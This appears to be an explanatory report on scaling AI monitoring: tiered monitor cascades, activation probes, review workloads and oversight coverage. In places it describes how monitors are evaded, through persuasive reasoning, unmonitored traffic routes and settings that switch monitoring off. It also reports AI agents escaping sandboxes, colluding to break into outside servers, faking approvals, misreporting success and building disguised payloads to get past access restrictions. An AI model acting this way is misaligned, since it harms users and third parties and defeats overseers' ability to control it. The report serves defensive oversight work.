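# Scaling AI oversight: hierarchies of monitors, load balancing and federated learning

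## Why is it hard to watch a very large number of AI systems?

AI monitoring means examining what an AI system does, while it works or soon afterwards, to catch harmful behaviour that training and testing failed to prevent. A company's engineers can read the records of a few systems, but not of tens of thousands. Many of these systems are *agents*, which are programs built on a language model. They pursue a goal over many steps, writing code, editing files and operating other software, with little human direction between steps.

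Developers therefore use other programs to do most of the reading. They then have to decide which program reads what, which cases a person should review, where the computing happens, and who may see the records when several organisations each hold some of them. In this report, a *monitor* is any program, model or person that examines an AI system's activity and flags what looks harmful. A *session* is one continuous piece of work by an AI system, including its inputs, outputs and actions.

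### What a monitor reads and what a flag sets off

The transcript of a session records the prompts (the instructions and material given to the system), the outputs (the text or code it produced) and the tool calls (its requests to other software, for example to run a command or send an e-mail). It often also includes the chain of thought, the written reasoning in which the model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also examines the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company's first screening uses activation probes, lightweight classifiers that search this activity for worrying patterns.

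Tool calls matter more than they did two years ago. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. A bad tool call takes effect as soon as it runs, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it.

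A monitor can do worse when it has more to read. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, found that in an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). A plausible written justification can apparently lead a monitor not to flag an action. This is one incident, so the size of the gap probably shouldn't carry much weight.

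The fastest response to a flag is to block the action before it takes effect. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs an *online* monitor that checks every action of its internal research and engineering agents before it happens, usually within seconds. An *offline* monitor reads the transcript afterwards, so it can only pass the case to a higher tier of monitoring or to a person, which is called *escalation*. The person at the end of the chain can stop the agent, withdraw its access or halt a training run.

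In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a fault in the settings of DNS, the internet's address book, to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its frontier models while it strengthened the containment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

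Oversight can also be slow. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company found out ten weeks later, on 28 September. Offline code review has shorter delays. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents lags by about 30 minutes, and that at both OpenAI and Anthropic the risk score can arrive after someone has already merged the code.

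### How much there is to watch

The fullest public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, and are the company's own count. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and the online monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions. It blocked roughly one in 47,000, a rate that Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also gives. That is about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. If a billion decisions were spread evenly over the month, each of the 30,000 agents would have made one about every 80 seconds, day and night.

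No one person can watch 30,000 agents directly. Anthropic has a little over 3,500 staff, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia's summary of a study the company made of its own workforce. The agents' combined hours passed those of the staff in March, and by August the ratio was six to one. That ratio must cover a narrower set of agents, because 30,000 agents running without a break would work more than thirty times as many hours as 3,500 people. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their own agents produced.

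The same pressure shows outside the laboratories. GitHub, where programmers store and share most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), and inside Anthropic human review of code had become the bottleneck. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the change from ordinary software to agents as a move from issuing commands to allocating attention, so the supervisor's job is now largely to decide where to look.

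### One monitor and ten million sessions

The difficulty of deciding where to look comes more from arithmetic than from AI. Suppose a fleet of AI systems produces 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them are harmful, and a single monitor reads every one. These numbers are illustrative, and later sections use them again.

The volume, at least, is realistic. Anthropic's offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the flag rate at one to two per 1,000. If both figures describe the same traffic, the monitor processes between 7 and 14 million transcripts a day. The comparison is rough because a transcript may not be a whole session as defined here.

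The *base rate* is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 1 in 100,000. *Recall* is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags. Let it be 90%, so that the monitor catches 90 of the 100 and misses 10. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags by mistake. Let it be 1%. That looks like a good monitor, and this is what it produces in a day:

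| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

There are about 100,000 false flags for 90 true ones. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0009$$

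or about one flag in 1,100. The monitor errs on only one harmless session in a hundred, but there are so many harmless sessions that its errors bury its successes.

If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the day's flags take about 8,340 hours to review. That is the work of about 1,040 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, every day of the week, or about 1,460 reviewers if each works five days a week. A reviewer would get through 96 cases in a shift and find a real one about once in twelve shifts, so he or she would probably be reading less closely by then.

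Better recall would not reduce the reviewers' workload, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful sessions would add ten true flags and still raise the 100,000 false ones. The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on the false-positive rate, and halving that rate would reduce the number to about 520. For even half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one harmless session in 111,000. Operators can usually lower the false-positive rate somewhat by raising the threshold, the score above which a session is flagged, but this also lets more harmful sessions through. A second, more careful monitor placed between the first one and the reviewers can remove most of the false flags, but then no person looks at the flags it removes. Anthropic does something similar, since only about 50 of its 100,000 weekly flags reach a person. At five minutes each, those would take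 about four hours a week to review, though cases that reach this stage presumably take longer.

### Where the simple example flatters the monitor

The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and it depends heavily on what counts as harmful. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions of coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from the traffic of her organisation, Transluce. She found severe cases of agents evading a monitor in around 2% of sessions, and of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2%. Some agents merged code without authorisation, and some falsely claimed to have a reviewing agent's approval.

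At a base rate of 2%, the same monitor would raise 180,000 true flags and 98,000 false ones. Nearly two flags in three would be correct, but the operator would need almost 2,900 reviewers because there would be so many real problems to review. The workload therefore depends on what the operator wants to catch. An operator looking for break-ins and one looking for every exaggerated progress report would have different workloads, even with identical software. Google DeepMind's experience supports this. After its prototype had reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, the company said that most of the events the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or excess zeal, not hostile intent.

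The 90% recall figure is even less certain, because an operator can't calculate it from the day's results. The ten missed sessions are among 9.9 million unflagged ones, and someone reading those at random would go through nearly a million, on average, for each one found. In practice, developers have to plant or replay known bad behaviour and count how much of it the monitor catches, which measures recall only on the behaviour they thought of. Recall can also change when a developer swaps in a new model because, as Help Net Security points out, the monitor keeps comparing the new model with the old one's usual behaviour until someone updates the rules.

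The example also assumes that the monitor reads everything. *Coverage* is the share of activity that some monitor examines, and it can be lower than the monitor's owner believes. OpenAI has reported coverage of about 99.9% for its internal coding traffic. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, tested that monitoring in July and August 2026. They found that about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have escaped review between May and July. If harm is spread evenly across the traffic, a gap of that size cuts the day's catch in the running example from 90 to 81. But harm may well be uneven, because an agent with something to hide would have good reason to use an unwatched route, and the testers also found two client-controlled settings that switched the monitoring off. OpenAI says it has since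 fixed most of these faults.

Monitoring is also expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen note that storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call quickly becomes impractical for an ordinary company, and that real-time classifiers of the kind Anthropic built to check its models' outputs can add more than 20% to the cost of running the model. They recommend monitoring more closely where the stakes are higher, so an agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications.

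Some harms, such as collusion or a failure that spreads from one agent to the next, arise only across a group of agents and not within any single session. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* warns that methods designed for individual agents may not work for large populations. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had coordinated through a message board improvised inside a package manager, a tool for distributing software. A monitor that judges each transcript alone could pass many such messages as harmless.

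### Three techniques for spreading the work

A hierarchy of monitors, load balancing and federated learning solve different problems, and the running example shows that none is much of a substitute for another. All three spread monitoring over more machines or people, and discussions of large-scale oversight tend to conflate them.

In a hierarchy, the cheap monitor first reads all 10 million sessions, a more expensive one then reads the 100,089 it flags, and people read what is left. This arrangement changes which cases reach a person and how many reviewers the operator must hire.

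Load balancing determines which machine checks each session. Ten million sessions a day is about 116 a second. If a machine needs two seconds for each, the operator needs at least 232 machines, and more at busy hours. A good rule for sending each new session to a machine with room keeps the queue short, so flags arrive early enough to act on. It doesn't reduce the number of false flags, because the same monitor still raises the 99,999 shown in the table above.

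Federated learning is a way to train a monitor on data held in separate places. Suppose the sessions take place inside twenty banks that may not share their clients' records with each other. A coordinator sends every bank a copy of the current monitor. Each bank trains its copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The coordinator averages these changes into a new version and sends that out for another round. If this works, the final monitor has better recall or fewer false positives than any bank could have achieved by training one alone. Somebody still has to read the monitor's flags, and federated learning does not help decide who should.

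### Centralised, distributed and decentralised oversight

The choice of monitoring technique doesn't settle who owns the records or who makes the decisions. In *centralised* oversight, the records go to one place, where one party examines them and decides what to do. *Distributed* oversight spreads the examination over many machines, perhaps in several countries, but one owner controls them all, sets the rules and can look at any session. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own agents this way. Because every machine applies the same rules, one mistaken rule causes errors on all of them at once, so they are not independent monitors, though they may look that way from outside.

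In *decentralised* oversight, several parties observe and decide, and none of them sees everything. This arrangement is often unplanned. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. The record of what the agents did is split among several companies that don't share it. The model's developer might have the prompts, while the bank has the client files and an identity-checking firm has the log of its own calls. Each could correctly find nothing wrong in its own part and still miss a problem that only shows when the parts are combined.

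Oversight that uses federated learning can still be centralised. The twenty banks keep their records in-house, but the coordinator alone may decide what the monitor should look for. Decentralised oversight can also include hierarchies, with each bank running its own tiers of monitors.

The European Union's AI Act divides enforcement between national market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office. It also divides duties among the company that provides a model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls the result a problem of "many hands". The Act relies largely on providers to disclose what the others need to know, and the paper argues that this does not adequately address such fragmented responsibility when the systems are agents.

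## How do tiers of cheap and expensive monitors work, and what do they save?

Engineers call a hierarchy of cheap and expensive monitors *tiered monitoring* or a *cascade*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in pictures, in which a quick test rejected the easy cases and slower tests handled the ambiguous ones. The approach suits AI monitoring because harmful sessions are rare and even a weak monitor can classify most harmless ones correctly.

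### From a probe to a person

The first tier is often an activation probe, as it is at OpenAI. Activations are long lists of numbers: as a language model reads or writes, each layer of its network computes one list for every token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest kind of probe, the linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

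$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Probes add little computation because they read activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of monitor using Google's open model Gemma 3. Probing every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. However, the operator of a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting the model over the internet usually doesn't have.

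Training a probe to score text as it appears takes care because each label applies to a whole exchange, and the first half of a harmful exchange may be harmless. If training penalised the probe for scoring that first half as harmless, the probe would learn to score every opening as slightly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. They also gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's score for harm was highest, which heavily penalises a confident false alarm but barely penalises a low score on a harmless opening. Each change reduced the number of missed cases, and using both worked best.

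The resulting probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, and better than a model a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also supports using probes as a first tier. In its preliminary tests, activation probes outperformed much larger language models acting as monitors.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the case goes to the second tier, typically a language model that reads the text itself. The developer has either trained this model further for monitoring or given it written instructions. It can use context that a probe misses and reason in writing before it decides, but the operator pays for a full model run each time. A tier can also read a summary instead of the whole session. Any case the second tier flags goes to a person.

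### Cost and recall

Let *c*₁ be the cost of running the first monitor on one session, *c*₂ the cost of running the second, and *p* the share of sessions that the first one escalates. Every session incurs the first cost and a fraction *p* of them also incur the second, so the expected cost per session is

$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

The cascade costs less than running the second monitor on everything as long as the escalation rate *p* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the first and second monitors. If the first monitor costs a hundredth as much as the second, the cascade is cheaper at any escalation rate below 99%. A third tier adds its own cost multiplied by the share of all sessions that reach it.

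Recall multiplies. If the first tier catches a share *r*₁ of the harmful sessions, and the second catches a share *r*₂ of the harmful sessions *that it receives*, the recall of the whole cascade is

$$R = r_1 \times r_2$$

A session that the first tier misses never reaches a later monitor, so *R* cannot exceed *r*₁, however good the second tier is.

In the running example, the first monitor passes on 90 harmful sessions and 99,999 harmless ones a day. Suppose a second monitor checks these and flags 95% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. It passes on 85.5 harmful sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, for a total of about 1,086 flags. At five minutes each, these take 90 hours to review, which requires 11 to 12 reviewers a day instead of 1,040. About one flag in 13 is now real, so a reviewer who checks 96 cases in a shift finds seven or eight harmful sessions, compared with about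 one every twelve shifts before. However, the second monitor dismisses 4.5 of the harmful sessions that the first caught each day, so the cascade catches 85.5 of the 100 harmful sessions instead of 90.

Suppose a first read costs a hundredth of a cent, a second read costs one cent, and five minutes of a reviewer's time costs four dollars. The cascade then costs about $1,000 a day for the first tier, $1,000 for the second and $4,340 for the reviewers. Sending the first monitor's flags straight to people would cost about $401,000 a day. Running the second monitor on every session would cost $100,000 a day before any human review. At these prices, the second tier mainly saves labour and the first mainly saves computation.

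The 1% false-positive rate is probably too low for the second monitor, because the harmless sessions that reach it already looked suspicious and are harder to clear than ordinary traffic. A monitor that is tested on everyday sessions and then placed second in a cascade will likely wrongly flag a larger share of harmless sessions than the test suggested.

### A two-stage monitor with measured errors

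Anthropic has published error rates for each stage of one of its cascades, so these assumptions can be checked. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how software decides which commands may run without the programmer's approval.

Fixed rules first let through actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can undo. Everything else goes to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first stage, the model answers "block" or "allow" in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "block", it checks the action again, this time reasoning in writing. Both stages read the same text, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives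 the reason and can try a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in the programmer.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and blocked the rest, nearly 5% of the harmless actions that reached it (0.4 divided by 8.5). That is almost five times the rate assumed in the running example. At that rate, the example would produce about 4,800 flags a day and need 50 reviewers, still a twentieth of the number the first monitor alone would require.

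On the synthetic leaks, the second stage kept 96% of the true alarms, so the loss in recall was close to the assumed one. On the real cases it kept only 89%. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a piece of work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite its history. Asking the model to reason for longer would not obviously fix this, and the company says that the changes to the instructions it has tried do more harm than good.

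### Setting the first threshold

Lowering the first threshold raises the recall of the whole cascade but sends more sessions to the second tier. The table below shows the running example at four thresholds. The recall at each false-positive rate is invented, but the shrinking gains are typical. The second tier still has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and the first monitor costs a hundredth as much to run as the second.

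| First tier: false-positive rate | First tier: recall | Sessions escalated | Computing cost, compared with the second monitor on everything | Harmful sessions caught | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 10,070 | 1.1% | 66.5 | 2 |
| 1% | 90% | 100,089 | 2% | 85.5 | 11–12 |
| 5% | 97% | 500,092 | 6% | 92 | 53 |
| 10% | 99% | 1,000,089 | 11% | 94 | 105 |

Moving from the second row to the third catches between six and seven more harmful sessions a day and needs about 42 more reviewers. The next step catches two more and needs another 52. Computing costs stay at about a ninth of the full price even in the last row, so the number of reviewers limits how far the threshold can fall. The reviewer figures for the lower rows are probably too high, because the first monitor scored the extra sessions that a lower threshold sends to the second monitor as only mildly suspicious, and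 the second should dismiss them more easily.

An operator can also set the second tier's threshold. The usual choice is a generous first threshold and a strict second one, which is how Anthropic tuned its monitor for Claude Code. A false flag in the first tier leads to one more read, whereas a false flag at the end takes up a person's time or blocks a legitimate user.

No threshold eliminates the trade-off between misses and false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open, and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms. The models also varied widely, so replacing one with another can shift this balance as much as moving the threshold.

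### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's cascade for conversations with Claude is the best-documented one in commercial use. It is meant to stop users from getting serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and caused it to refuse another 0.38% of conversations.

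That version used one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with the prompt that led to it. It resisted misuse better than the pair but needed 50% more computation. They then reduced the computation by first putting a smaller language model in front of the exchange classifier and later replacing that smaller model with a probe.

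| System | Computation (pair of classifiers = 100) | Share escalated | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | none | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | none | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 43 times less computation than the single exchange classifier (150 divided by 3.5). The formula for computation explains most of the pattern. In the version with two language models, the small one uses a third as much computation as the large one, and 10% of traffic goes on to the large one. Each exchange therefore takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation of a large-model run. The small model accounts for 77% of that, matching the paper's figure, so halving the escalation rate would save only about 12%. Replacing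 the small model with a probe that uses almost no computation leaves only the 5.5% of traffic that goes to the large model. Computation then falls to 0.055 of a large-model run, about eight times less, which also matches the paper's figure.

The tiers account for a factor of about 14 in the 43-fold cost reduction. The remaining factor of three comes from a newer, more efficient version of the large classifier.

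The last system refuses 0.05% of traffic, slightly more than the two before it (less than 0.04%) but much less than the original (0.38%). Anthropic measured this in a month-long trial on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting at the beginning of December 2025. In a fleet with 10 million sessions a day, the same rates would mean 550,000 escalations and 5,000 final flags a day, enough work for 52 reviewers. Anthropic's system refuses flagged requests automatically, so it has no review queue, but a false flag means that a user's legitimate chemistry question is refused.

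When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines its score with the larger classifier's, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, this combination missed fewer harmful exchanges than either monitor alone. The probe's errors also overlapped less with the larger classifier's than the small model's errors did. Monitors that make the same errors add little to each other, so a probe and a text classifier make a better pair than two text classifiers of different sizes. But combining scores can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe never escalates.

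As in the running example, nobody can calculate the system's recall from its real traffic, so Anthropic paid testers to look for weaknesses. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the version with two language models and two in 226,000 on the single exchange classifier. The paper calls the final system the most robust. With counts this small, the ranking could be due to chance, but the tests show no sign that the cheaper system lets more through.

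### Google DeepMind's probes and long inputs

Google DeepMind built a similar cascade to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks, and its research led to probes that now run in the commercial product. DeepMind's cascade (Kramár et al.) uses two thresholds where Anthropic's uses one. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Only prompts with scores in between, where the probe is unsure, go to the expensive monitor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash.

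With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were equally long, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, so the cheaper result presumably comes from a setting that sends fewer or shorter prompts. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe had been right about many of the prompts that Flash got wrong.

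Long inputs caused the most trouble. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, up to about a million tokens, that contained a harmful request among ordinary software code.

| Monitor | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
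| Selected probe (highest-scoring short stretch) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages across all tokens. If 500 tokens out of 900,000 are harmful, they contribute about 0.06% of the average, which is too little to detect. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens still outweigh the few harmful ones. The probe that the team selected for further work scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so the amount of harmless text around a harmful passage has little effect on the result.

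Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because they contain more harmless passages that could score high by accident. One of the alternative designs missed none of the harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Training directly on long prompts also worked well, but it cost 22 times as much because their activations don't fit in the chips' memory.

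These failures matter more in a cascade than an average error rate suggests. Suppose that ten of the 100 harmful sessions in the running example are very long, and the first tier is a linear probe that catches 90% of the short ones and 1% of the long ones. The probe passes on 81 harmful sessions instead of 90, and even a very capable second tier can't find the other nine because it never receives them. Agents' sessions tend to be long, so an operator who tests a probe only on short conversations could badly overestimate its recall.

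The selected probe also missed about 26% of harmful conversations that developed over several turns, while Flash missed about 14%. The study covers only one kind of misuse. It also covers only prompts, so it doesn't test whether a probe can recognise harm in what an agent writes or does partway through a session, which much of agent monitoring requires.

### Choosing the second monitor

A cheaper model can be the better second tier. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending. Pro raised false alarms on 7% of legitimate security questions, compared with 14% for Flash, but it missed 16% of short harmful prompts, compared with 9% for Flash. Pro also did slightly worse on the researchers' overall score, even though that score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

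How an operator uses the model also matters. *No One Monitor Fits All*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested five models with five monitoring strategies on two types of agent task and found that no strategy was best in every case. The simplest strategy is to show the monitor the record of the agent's work and ask for a verdict. In others, the monitor questions the agent, or two models argue for and against the agent's conduct before a third judges it. The simplest strategy was enough for GPT-5. GPT-4o, an older model, gained 0.31 in AUC from a blind debate, in which the judge sees the arguments but not the record. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, so a gain of 0.31 is very large.

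The weakest models, such as GPT-4o-mini, gained less from any of the strategies. More elaborate procedures mostly help models that are already fairly capable, which limits what an operator can do to improve a cheap second tier. Debate also takes several model runs per case, which raises *c*₂. This may be affordable in a cascade that escalates 1% of sessions, but it costs ten times as much in one that escalates 10%.

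Extra context sometimes made the monitors worse. On tasks where an agent had gamed its own success measure, the agent's written reasoning misled the monitors. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also found that monitors often do better with less information. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before its Claude Code monitor reads a session. The second tier in a cascade should therefore not automatically receive all the available context, even if the operator can afford it.

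All of this evidence comes from specific models and tasks, and the models in the ICLR comparison are no longer the strongest. An operator who changes the second-tier monitor has to test the cascade again and recheck the first tier's threshold, because the best threshold depends on how well the second tier clears false alarms.

### Which cases should go to a person

Most cascades escalate when the cheaper monitor is uncertain or flags something suspicious. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking medical cases that uses a different rule, based on how a hospital passes a patient from nurse to physician to specialist. For each case, one program selects several language-model agents with suitable medical roles, and another places them in up to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasoning and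 whether it recommends escalation.

A single recommendation to escalate sends a case to the tier above, which can reject it and send it back with comments. A final agent then reads all the opinions and writes the assessment. The system is meant more to improve the judgement on each case than to save money, and several agents may discuss a case that a filter would clear in one pass.

The tiered system outperformed single models and other groups of agents on four of five tests of safety in health care. On a triage test, which asks who should receive scarce medical care under a given ethical principle, it scored 62% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 57% for the best alternatives.

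The researchers also removed agents to see which tier mattered most. Safety fell furthest without the first tier, but the comparison is uneven because the first tier had three agents and the third had only one. A more informative test varied where the strongest models were placed. With the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above, the system was nearly as safe as with the strongest models everywhere. The opposite order was less safe. The recall formula predicts this, because an error in the first tier may never reach a tier that could correct it. A hospital with a few hundred cases a day could put its strongest models first, but an operator with 10 million sessions a day would then pay for the best model on every session, which is the expense a cascade is meant to avoid.

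Kim and colleagues also looked at when the system referred cases to a human clinician. It often did so when the agents' confidence was *higher*, in many cases above 0.90, because the stakes were high. The system had rated most of these cases as high or critical risk. The two-threshold cascade for Gemini instead escalates uncertain cases, so a case that the probe scores as clearly harmful gets no second check. The two rules can work together: uncertainty is a good reason to pay for a stronger model, and severity is a good reason to involve a person, who can take responsibility for shutting down an agent or calling a client. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

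People are not reliably a good last tier, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent and reviewed its commands. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about, so the experiment may understate what a programmer would catch at work. But ordinary users of Claude Code accept 97% of approval requests, which suggests that many of them don't read closely either.

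The damage inattentive reviewers do depends on their place in the chain. The testers rejected only six commands that the monitor had allowed. If either the monitor or a tester could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. If a person had to confirm every block, as in a cascade that ends with human review, they would have stopped only 137.

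Reviewers in the running example have better conditions than those testers. They have no other task to finish, and they know that two monitors have flagged each case and that about one in 13 is actually harmful. But overall recall is still the product of the recall at every tier, including theirs. If they recognise 90% of the harmful sessions they read, the number caught per day falls from 85.5 to 77, and if they recognise half, it falls to 43.

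## Should activity be read in full, sampled or summarised?

In a cascade, the stronger monitor reads only a small share of the traffic, about 1% of sessions in the running example. The ten harmful sessions that the first tier misses each day are in the other 99%. To look for them, an operator could have the stronger monitor read every session, or add a random sample to what it already reads. A model could also summarise each session so that hundreds fit into one reading.

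### Full reading at OpenAI

OpenAI chose to read its own coding agents' activity in full. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's strongest model. After each session ends, the monitor reads the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the agent's reasoning and every tool call with its result. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts the teams that investigate. People see only the sessions it reports.

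In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from staff testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000 to 90,000 sessions. At that rate, the fleet in the running example would produce between 110 and 500 alerts a day, enough work for one to five reviewers at five minutes per alert. The second monitor from the cascade, with its false-positive rate of 1%, would raise 100,000 false flags a day if it read the whole fleet. A small team can therefore handle the alerts from a monitor that reads everything, but only if the threshold is very strict. OpenAI's false-positive rate at moderate severity can't have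 been much above 0.005%, and a threshold that strict probably misses some real cases.

One case the monitor found shows why an operator might want activity read in full. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong, before switching to a method that respected the restriction. A monitor that saw only one of those steps could easily have passed it. OpenAI traced the behaviour to the wording of its instructions to the agent and changed them. Similar incidents then became rarer but didn't stop.

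Monitoring takes considerable computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's newer monitoring system uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. That system is a cascade that starts with probes, so giving every session to the strongest model would presumably use more.

OpenAI's coverage was also probably lower than the 99.9% it had reported, with mainly custom or local set-ups left out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR put coverage at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic after the outside test of the monitoring. METR's estimate and OpenAI's figure may not describe quite the same traffic. Rein and Kaufman (2026) explain in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the test covered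 the system only as it stood on and before 21 July.

### How much the agent's reasoning adds

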